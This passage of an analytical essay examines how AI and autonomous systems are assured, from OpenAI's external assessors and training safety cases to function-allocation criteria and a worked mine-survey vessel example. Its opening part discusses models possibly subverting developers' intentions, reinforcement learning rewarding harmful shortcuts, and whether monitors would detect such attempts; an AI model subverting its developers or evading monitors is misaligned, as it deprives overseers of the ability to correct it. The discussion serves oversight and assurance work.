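Outside assessors have begun to examine the argument from behaviour. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that a team of six from Apollo will work inside the company for four months and assess four claims:

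- training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions;
- strong tests do not bring out such behaviour;
- models have not attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable.

The third claim depends on the fourth. If monitors would notice every attempt, a million tasks with no detected attempts would support the claim that the rate is below three attempts per million tasks, but if they would notice only one attempt in ten, the same record would only support a rate below 30 per million.

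Apollo will publish two reports and can say how any redactions affect its conclusions. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a pledge by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

### Safety cases before training continues

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. It did not extend this to companies that build products on someone else's model, which leaves open who should make the safety case for a hospital's agent.

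After the summer's incidents, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposed applying the idea to the training process by requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Reinforcement learning is the stage that rewards a model for completing tasks, and it may reward a harmful shortcut by mistake. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power will be difficult, because new capabilities bring new complexity.

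In the procedure 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone outside the team that wrote the safety case writes a dissent report looking for flaws in it, and the training team has to respond. The head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist can each veto the training run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert within a set time, the run pauses automatically.

These guidelines' automatic pause could have shortened the delay on 20 September, and their dissent report is a sensible defence against assuming a system is safe, the mistake that spoiled the Nimrod aircraft's safety case. But the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the release of a finished agent, and everyone with a veto works for the company. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi considers them a large improvement but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for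 a sufficiently advanced system.

A safety case also needs a stated level of acceptable risk, because without one an assessor can't decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria, many adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% to 34%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Thresholds often used words like "severe" without a measurable condition. The scores reflect what companies had written down by 2025, and their practice may have been better or worse.

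OpenAI has since proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before a model passes each threshold. For the first threshold, the main test would be whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI says monitoring becomes harder as capability grows. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the thresholds.

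One proposal would measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options. Perplexity is easy to calculate and doesn't require a list of dangerous tasks. But OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is hard to compare between laboratories and doesn't capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. Two models could therefore have the same perplexity while only one could carry out a cyberattack, so a certifier would still have to test directly for that ability.

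## Deciding whether a capability needs autonomy

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra only after training it. A developer can sometimes foresee such an outcome, at much lower cost, by asking at the start whether the capability needs autonomy. Engineers and psychologists have proposed criteria for this choice since the 1950s. Most help to decide whether autonomy would be useful, but few address whether anyone could gather enough evidence to approve it.

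### Fitts's list and its critics

In 1951 a group led by the psychologist Paul Fitts published *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, which included a list of 11 comparisons between people and machines. People were better at detecting faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning from particular cases and exercising judgement. Machines were better at fast and precise responses, repetitive work, storing information briefly, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer who follows the list gives each task to whichever is better at it.

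Some of the entries are out of date, since machines now recognise many patterns better than people do. Those entries are easy to correct, but other criticisms are more fundamental. Jordan (1963), in *Allocation of Functions Between Man and Machines in Automated Systems*, argued that people and machines complement each other and that comparing them is a mistake. If a designer can describe a task precisely enough to score a person and a machine on it, the machine will usually score higher, and the person will be left with the tasks that nobody could describe that precisely.

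Dekker and Woods (2002) objected in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?* that giving a task to a machine also changes the tasks left to people. A sailor who no longer watches the temperature gauges has to watch the software that monitors them, and people do that badly when failures are rare. De Winter and Dodou (2014), in *Why the Fitts List Has Persisted Throughout the History of Function Allocation*, defended the list as a simple and general starting point, which seems fair for a first sketch of a design.

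Certification is difficult because "better" and "good enough" are different standards. A person may be adequate at steering a ship, and a machine that steers better may still have a failure rate that nobody can show to be acceptable.

### A level of automation for each function

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*, divided a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying it out. The designer chooses a level of automation for each function separately. The scale for selecting an action has ten levels, some of which are:

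- Level 1: the computer gives no help.
- Level 4: it suggests one action.
- Level 5: it carries out the suggestion if a person approves.
- Level 6: it gives the person a limited time to veto the action.
- Level 7: it acts and then informs the person.
- Level 10: it decides everything and ignores the person.

*A Briefing on Metrics and Risks for Autonomous Decision-Making in Aerospace Applications* (Frost, Goebel and Celaya) summarises how a designer then tests the choice. The main criteria are the effects on the operator: mental workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria are the reliability of the automation and the consequences of wrong decisions and actions.

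This is much better than a single choice between person and machine. On a burning ship, software could collect and analyse the sensor data at a high level of automation while an officer still has to approve sealing a compartment. But the method also shows that if the fire will reach the fuel in 60 seconds and the officer needs 90 seconds to understand the situation, approval at Level 5 comes too late. A 30-second veto window at Level 6 would be short enough, but the officer would have to decide whether to veto before understanding the situation.

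An accident in 1991 shows why the operator's awareness matters. Ice from the wings of an SAS airliner damaged its engines just after take-off, and the pilots reduced the power of one that was surging. An automatic system, designed to increase the throttle as the aircraft climbed, then increased the engine's power again. According to Frost and colleagues, the extra surges eventually destroyed the engines, and the pilots had to crash-land. Nobody died. The airline hadn't known the system existed, so it hadn't trained its pilots to deal with it.

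That throttle system was ordinary automation working near the top of the ten-level scale, so a high level does not make a system autonomous. An assessor also can't work out what evidence to ask for from the level alone. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rules for choosing a level or weighing the criteria against each other. Two competent designers could apply the method to the same ship and choose different levels.

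Operators may also ignore the level of autonomy a designer has chosen. Frost and colleagues describe a US Air Force study of simulated drones in which operators avoided the autonomous functions unless they had too little time to do the task themselves. A project that expects autonomy to reduce the workload should test whether people will use it.

### Conditions that favour autonomy

Defence and space agencies have tended to start from the mission. The US Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) lists six operational challenges in which autonomy can be valuable. The table shows them alongside the alternatives to autonomy, because each challenge makes some alternatives impractical but not others.

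| Challenge | What it may rule out | What may still work |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid decisions | A person making each decision | Fixed rules |
| Large or varied data | A person examining everything | Software that selects what a person should examine |
| Intermittent communications | Continuous remote control | A crew, or a plan loaded in advance |
| Complex coordination | People coordinating by hand | Automated scheduling |
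| Danger | A crew on board | Remote control |
| Long missions | A crew on board | Remote operators working in shifts, or a fixed route |

A capability can need speed without needing autonomy, although speed is the challenge that people most often treat as proof of that need. The Swift space telescope responds to gamma-ray bursts (brief flashes of high-energy radiation) using state machines, which follow conditions and routines that programmers wrote in advance. *Enabling and Enhancing Astrophysical Observations with Autonomous Systems* (2020) argues that a more autonomous design would make better decisions in changing conditions and handle more spacecraft. That may be true for future missions, but Swift is already fast enough without one. The Defense Science Board itself gives the example of the American payment card industry, whose automated tools monitor more than 1,200 transactions a second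 and identify fraudulent ones within 10 milliseconds.

Danger alone is an equally weak reason for autonomy, because remote control can also keep people out of danger. In October 2025 the Royal Navy (2025) reported that sailors, marines and soldiers in Portsmouth had piloted five small boats as they escorted a warship 500 miles away in Scotland. Nobody had to be on board. The navy's announcement calls these remotely piloted boats "autonomous". The Defense Science Board found in 2016 that the vast majority of the US military's robots and uncrewed vehicles were also remotely operated.

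The case for autonomy is strong when several challenges combine to rule out every alternative. For example, a boat might have to work in a minefield while an enemy jams its radio and nearby ships move unpredictably. The mines rule out a crew, the jamming rules out remote control, and the other ships' movements rule out a fixed route.

The same challenges make the system harder to assure. Nobody can supervise decisions that are too fast for a person, or monitor a system in use when communications fail. The Defense Science Board notes that companies can often simplify the surroundings for an autonomous system or leave the hard parts of the job to people, while armed forces may be able to do neither. A project can therefore satisfy most of the six conditions and still be nearly impossible to certify.

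The board's task was to identify the problems the Pentagon had to solve to use autonomy more widely, so it had little reason to look for cases where autonomy was unnecessary. The Federation of American Scientists also observed in *Autonomous Military Technology at a “Tipping Point”* that the board did not consider catastrophic failures in any depth. The board's list is useful for finding candidates for autonomy, but not for deciding which ones to approve.

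### Onboard autonomy in space

NASA has a better case for autonomy than most organisations, because the speed of light limits remote control. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars. If it takes 20 minutes in total for a picture to reach Earth and a command to return, a rover moving at 4 centimetres per second travels 48 metres before the command arrives.

A long communication delay doesn't always make autonomy necessary, because a rover can stop and wait for instructions. If its operators approve 50 metres of driving a day, a 5-kilometre journey takes 100 days. Autonomous driving might save most of that time, and the mission's planners can decide what the time is worth. A lander can't stop during its descent to wait for instructions, so remote control is impossible, but automation may be enough. Viking 1 landed on Mars in 1976 using a program that its designers had fixed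 in advance.

Fong (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, a NASA presentation, lists six circumstances in which "autonomy is needed":

- decisions have to come faster than communications allow;
- time-critical decisions have to happen on board;
- the data on board supports better decisions than the limited data sent to Earth;
- local decisions make the system more robust and its architecture simpler;
- autonomy reduces cost or improves performance;
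- differences in the skill of human operators are unacceptable.

The first two are needs, although automation may meet them. The others mostly describe advantages. If autonomy counts as "needed" whenever it reduces cost or improves performance, almost any proposal qualifies. The cost also has to include assurance, and Fong says in the same presentation that autonomous systems are difficult to verify and assure. An ordinary autopilot already removes many differences in skill.

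A form that NASA (2023) prepared for a workshop on autonomy has its steps in a sensible order. Participants first describe a mission objective, such as fetching a sample that an earlier rover left more than 5 kilometres away, and then an autonomous capability that could achieve it. But the objective has to be one "to be addressed with autonomy", so the choice between autonomy and its alternatives has already been made. A neutral version would request the objective without mentioning autonomy.

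Astrobee, a small robot that flies inside the International Space Station, has a more limited design. According to NASA slides, mission control uploads a plan, the robot carries it out, and people on the ground can intervene remotely. If something goes wrong, the robot can stop, end the task or return. It needs to navigate and recover from faults by itself, but it doesn't need to choose its mission.

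### Non-AI alternatives and agents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023. Organisations that follow it consider viable non-AI alternatives alongside the resources needed to manage an AI system's risks. They also gather enough information about the system's context and effects to make an initial decision about whether to design or deploy it.

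This puts the comparison in the right place, but the framework has no formula for making it and sets no level of risk at which a project must stop. The comparison is also about AI rather than autonomy. A remotely controlled boat may use a neural network to highlight objects on the operator's screen while the operator chooses every action. Rejecting the boat because it contains AI would lose a useful design. After accepting the AI, the project would still have to decide whether the boat should steer itself.

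An alternative has to meet the same standards as the autonomous system it would replace. Remote control is often easier to approve than autonomy, but it is not necessarily safe or cheap. Crews on the ground operate Britain's Watchkeeper drones, yet Airforce Technology reported in 2022 that accidents had destroyed seven of them and that the programme had a capital spending limit of £931.8 million.

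Companies that sell language models give similar advice about agents. In *Building Effective Agents* (2024), Anthropic recommends the simplest solution that works, which may mean not building an agent. It distinguishes an agent, in which the model chooses the steps, from a workflow, in which ordinary code fixes the steps and calls the model at certain points. Agents suit open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps they will take. OpenAI's *A Practical Guide to Building Agents* (2025) recommends agents for tasks that require difficult judgements, have rules too complicated to maintain, or depend heavily on unstructured information such as emails. It says a deterministic solution may be enough for other tasks.

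There is little reason to use an agent when a shorter workflow handles the cases that matter. In a customer refund workflow, for example, a model reads an email and extracts the order number, and ordinary code checks the date and price and pays the refund. If each of three steps is 99% reliable and errors are independent, the workflow succeeds 97% of the time. An agent that takes 20 equally reliable steps and corrects none of its errors succeeds 82% of the time.

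These criteria are good at filtering out unnecessary agents. They are weaker on the tasks that remain, because when a task's rules are too complicated to write down, an assessor has no specification to check the agent against. The guides recommend testing and safeguards for such tasks, but they don't explain how to recognise a task that should not be given to an agent because assessors can't get the evidence to show it would be safe.

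### The Royal Navy's go/no-go step

Spayne and colleagues include this decision in their process for assuring a system throughout its life. At the go/no-go step, which comes before monitoring and disposal, the organisation answers questions about cost and feasibility, including whether the system needs to be autonomous at that cost and which aspects of it need to be.

This step comes closest of all the criteria to what a certifier needs, because the cost of assurance counts against autonomy and the decision can apply to part of a system. But the paper doesn't list the questions. The step also comes after the risk assessment, which could be long and expensive. An organisation could save some of that work by first making a rough comparison of autonomy with people, remote control and automation, then returning to the decision once it knows the risks better.

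The paper gives one specific test, which is whether a critical safety function requires autonomy because neither people nor automation can achieve it. Spayne and colleagues write that an autonomous system is typically unlikely to reach production otherwise.

A fighter pilot who loses consciousness in a dive shows how the navy's test would work. Recovering the aircraft is critical, but the pilot can't do it and remote control would be too slow. US Air Force F-16s carry a system that predicts a collision with the ground, takes control and pulls up. In 2016 it saved an unconscious student pilot over Arizona. Because the system's designers could define the response in advance, the aircraft needs automation rather than autonomy under the navy's test.

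Used as a rule, the test would be too strict. A driverless taxi would fail it because people can drive taxis, even though Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. A Mars rover would also fail, because finding rocks is not a safety function. The word "unachievable" also has no clear meaning without a required level of performance. For example, a person can watch a radar screen all night, but may not be able to miss fewer than one ship in 10,000 while doing it.

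Spayne and colleagues present the test as an observation about which projects usually succeed, but the news article they cite doesn't support that claim. The test works better as a warning that, if people or automation can already do the job well enough, an autonomous system has to offer a benefit large enough to justify the effort of assuring it.

### Questions in order

The useful parts of these criteria fit into six questions:

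1. What must the capability achieve, and how often may it fail?
2. Can people, remote control, automation or a combination of them achieve it?
3. If not, which single function needs autonomy?
4. What evidence would the approving body require for that function?
5. Can the developer gather that evidence before use, and at what cost?
6. If not, will the organisation change the use, accept a weaker claim or stop?

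The requirement should describe the task without mentioning a technology. For example, "we need to find the mines in this channel without sending a crew into it" allows several solutions, whereas "we need an autonomous minehunter" allows only one. The requirement should also include a failure rate or some other measure, so that people can tell whether an alternative is adequate.

When comparing alternatives, a developer should consider a well-designed version of each. Remote control can be combined with automatic stopping, and a fixed route with a person who handles exceptions. Comparing an autonomous ship planned for 2030 with the remote control of 2010 would be misleading. The developer should also include the new dangers each option creates. McDermid and Parsons (2023), in *Introducing Autonomous Systems into Operations*, point out that deploying an autonomous system can introduce new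 risks, including some from how staff interact with it. An uncrewed boat keeps a crew out of danger, but other sailors may have to lift it out of rough water.

Making only one function autonomous keeps the difficult part of the safety case small. McDermid and colleagues argue that existing safety processes still apply to autonomous systems but need additional methods, especially where machine learning handles perception and decisions. If only choosing the route requires autonomy, engineers can assess the engine, the steering and the emergency stop in the usual way. Profiling the system with INSYTE, the framework for describing how assurable an AI system is, can show early where evidence will be scarce.

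The developer should estimate how much evidence it will need before paying for a prototype. A first estimate often takes only a few minutes, because it requires only a target failure rate and a fleet size. The developer should also decide in advance which result would end the project, because its leaders will find it much harder to accept that the evidence is missing after spending several years and a large budget.

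If the developer cannot get the evidence, it can limit the system to an easier environment and ask the questions again. The approving body can also openly accept a weaker claim for a limited time, with a plan for withdrawing the system. Spayne and colleagues include an emergency withdrawal plan in their last step, but it would be more useful before the first deployment. If neither option leaves a capability worth having, the organisation should stop.

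### When withholding autonomy costs lives

The strongest objection to this caution is that refusing a safer machine also causes deaths. If a driverless car would have avoided a crash, a regulator who kept it off the road shares some responsibility for the injuries. Nobody can identify the people the car would have saved, so their deaths attract less attention than deaths the car causes.

People sometimes make fatal decisions that software would have avoided. Frost and colleagues describe an experiment in which airline pilots flew a damaged aircraft in a simulator, using a program that ranked landing sites. In one scenario with bad weather, some crews chose a longer runway with worse conditions over the program's first choice. Nearly all of them crashed fatally, while the crews who followed the ranking generally landed safely.

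This is good evidence for having the program on board, but weaker evidence for letting it land the aircraft. The evidence comes from one simulated scenario, and the crews who accepted the program's advice did well while keeping control. The gain came from automating the analysis, and the crews could still have rejected a ranking based on a faulty sensor.

Waiting to use autonomy can mean losing science rather than lives. *Advancing the Scientific Frontier with Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (2020) argues that institutional barriers have kept autonomy out of planetary missions even after successful demonstrations in flight. The lost science matters, and a failed rover doesn't injure bystanders, so a space agency can reasonably accept weaker evidence than a road regulator.

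A calculation shows when uncertainty is acceptable for a system that may kill people. Suppose a city expects 100 deaths a year on the journeys that a new driverless fleet would take over. A good system would prevent 50 of those deaths each year, and a bad one would cause 100 more. The city can therefore expect the fleet to save lives only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the system is good.

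If monitoring would let the city detect and stop a bad system within three months, the expected loss falls from 100 lives to 25, and the city needs to be only one-third sure that the system is good. This is a good argument for releasing a system in stages, but it depends on noticing the problem in time. A small fleet might not have enough crashes in three months to reveal a doubled death rate.

The calculation also depends on the alternative. If fitting automatic emergency braking to human-driven cars would prevent 30 of the 100 deaths, a good driverless fleet would save only 20 more lives than the braking would. A bad fleet would cause 130 more deaths in a full year, or about 32 more if the city stopped it within three months. Even with fast monitoring, the city now has to be more than 60% sure that the fleet is good.

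The objection is therefore right that an approving body shouldn't refuse a system forever just because it hasn't been shown to be safe. The body should estimate the harm that refusal will cause. But deaths count in favour of autonomy only if remote control, automation or better equipment for human operators can't prevent them.

### An illustrative example: a mine-survey vessel

The figures in the following example are assumptions unless a source is named. A navy has to survey a shipping channel 20 kilometres long and 2 kilometres wide and report the position of anything that may be a mine. With lanes 100 metres apart, a boat has to travel 400 kilometres, which takes 54 hours at 4 knots (7.4 kilometres per hour).

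Mine clearance is dangerous and monotonous, which is a good reason to remove the crew. The Defense Science Board found that the US Navy had already divided the work by function. An autonomous underwater vehicle searched for mines, while operators disposed of them with a remotely controlled vehicle from a crewed ship in the minefield. Spayne and colleagues suggest that mine hunting may need a mix of two uncrewed states, one for routine low-risk voyages and one for extreme danger, with the option of regaining control as the risk changes.

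The boat could hurt people by colliding with another vessel or by missing a mine that later sinks a ship. Specialists ashore can examine the sonar pictures without time pressure, so the search for mines doesn't require autonomous decisions. The navy can test the search with dummy mines. Deciding how the boat should avoid collisions is harder.

Suppose the approving body allows at most 10⁻⁶ dangerous collisions per hour. Ten boats that each work 2,000 hours a year accumulate 20,000 hours in total. If they go a year without a dangerous collision, that supports a claim, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ per hour, which is 150 times the target. The fleet would need 150 years to accumulate the 3 million collision-free hours that the target requires.

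| | Remote control | Automated route in a closed area | Autonomy with a collision guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what chooses the course | An operator ashore | Staff, before the survey | Software on the boat |
| What it needs | A reliable radio link and enough operators | Authority to keep other vessels out | Neither |
| Main evidence | Operator training and tests of the automatic stop | Records of intrusions and staged intrusions | Long trials of the software, staged encounters for the guard, and evidence about common causes of failure |

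**Remote control.** The Royal Navy's trial suggests that operators could steer the boats from hundreds of miles away. If each operator can steer for 1,200 hours a year, the fleet needs about 17 operators. The existing approvals for equipment and for trained people would cover most of this arrangement.

The boat also has to do something sensible when the link fails. At 4 knots it travels about 250 metres in two minutes, so a simple timer should stop the propeller after a few seconds without a signal. Stopping in a shipping channel carries some risk, because a large ship may be heading towards the boat, but the navy can add lights and a radio warning. With remote control, the navy still has to show a low collision rate, but it can rely partly on what it knows about trained sailors steering slow boats.

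**An automated route in a closed area.** The navy could instead close the channel during the survey and program the boat to follow fixed lanes. The boat would stop if it crossed the boundary. It wouldn't have to interpret the movements of other ships, so a table could list its response to each combination of inputs.

Some vessels will enter the area by mistake. Suppose this happens once every 500 hours, and a boat following its lanes would collide with one intruder in 1,000. The collision rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, twice the target. If a person watching a radar screen ashore stops the boat in time nine times out of ten, the rate falls to 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, a fifth of the target.

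The navy can collect most of the evidence for these figures cheaply. It can count intrusions into closed areas without running the boats, and use the recorded tracks to calculate how often a lane would cross an intruder's path. About 30 staged intrusions without a miss would support the claim that the watcher misses no more than one in ten. The watcher may still miss the most dangerous intrusions, such as a small wooden boat that hardly appears on radar. But even if the watcher stopped no collisions, the rate would be only twice the target.

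**Autonomy with an independent collision guard.** If the channel has to stay open and the link is unreliable, the boat must steer around other ships on its own. The navy could add a guard, a separate runtime monitor with its own radar that stops the boat when anything comes too close.

Suppose the boat meets another vessel once an hour. The navigation software makes a dangerous mistake in one encounter in 1,000, and the guard fails to respond in one encounter in 1,000. If these failures are independent, both occur in the same encounter once in a million:

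10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶

The system then meets its target, and the tests look feasible. The navigation software must run for about 3,000 hours without a dangerous mistake, which ten boats can complete in eight weeks. The guard must get through 3,000 staged encounters without a miss.

But the two figures alone don't show that the failures are independent. If the guard always fails in the same encounters as the software, the collision rate is 10⁻³ per hour, 1,000 times the target. Even if the guard fails in only one in 100 of the encounters where the software has made a mistake, the rate is 10⁻⁵ per hour, still ten times the target. Heavy rain could cause such a joint failure by hiding a wooden fishing boat from both radars.

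The navy therefore has to test the guard in situations where the navigation software makes a mistake. It would need about 3,000 of them to show that the guard fails in no more than one in 1,000. At one mistake per 1,000 hours, finding that many would take 3 million hours, the same 150 years as before. A simulator could find them in about 30 hours on 100 computers that each run 1,000 times faster than real time, but the result would be only as accurate as the simulated rain and radar.

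The guard may also be more complex than it looks. A boat that stops won't run into anybody, but a cargo ship travelling at 15 knots covers 300 metres in about 39 seconds and could hit the stopped boat. If the guard has to decide which way to move, it needs to predict the other ship's course, and engineers then have to assure a second decision-making system.

**Combining the claims.** An assessor also has to combine the confidence in each part. Suppose they are 95% sure that the navigation software meets its limit and 95% sure that the guard meets its own. There is a 5% doubt about each, and in the worst case these doubts don't overlap. The assessor is then guaranteed only 90% confidence that both claims are true:

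1 − (0.05 + 0.05) = 0.90

This calculation applies to the assessor's belief in the two claims. It doesn't mean that a bad guard has a 10% chance of passing its test, since it would still have to pass on its own. Adding a claim of independence with another 5% of doubt lowers the guaranteed confidence to 85%. To guarantee 95% confidence in all three claims, the assessor would need about 98.3% confidence in each. More testing can provide that confidence for the software and the guard, but to be that confident of independence, the assessor must also understand what could make both fail.

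In peacetime, the automated route is the best choice if the navy can close the channel; otherwise, remote control is. The navy can also combine them, with each boat following its lanes automatically and an operator taking over when another vessel approaches. If each encounter takes five minutes and each boat meets traffic once an hour, one person could look after three boats. In about 15% of encounters, another boat would need attention before the operator had finished with the first, but it could usually stop and wait.

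Including these options changes the estimated harm of withholding autonomy. Suppose crewed minehunters would strike a mine once in five years and lose ten sailors each time, an average of two deaths a year. Ten autonomous boats at the limit of the first year's evidence, 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ collisions per hour, would have three collisions a year. At such a low speed, perhaps one collision in 20 would kill somebody, which is 0.15 deaths a year. The boats would save lives overall despite falling far short of the 10⁻⁶ target. However, some of the risk would pass from sailors to fishermen who had not agreed to it.

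Remote control would also keep those sailors out of the minefield. Their deaths are a reason to remove the crew, but a reason for autonomy only when the link is too unreliable for remote control and the channel has to stay open. In a war, both might be true. A senior duty holder could then approve the autonomous boats for that channel on the weaker claim, stating the expected collisions and setting a date to review the decision. The trials would have to include jamming and decoys, because a safe year in peacetime would be little evidence of how the boats behave when somebody is trying to make them collide.
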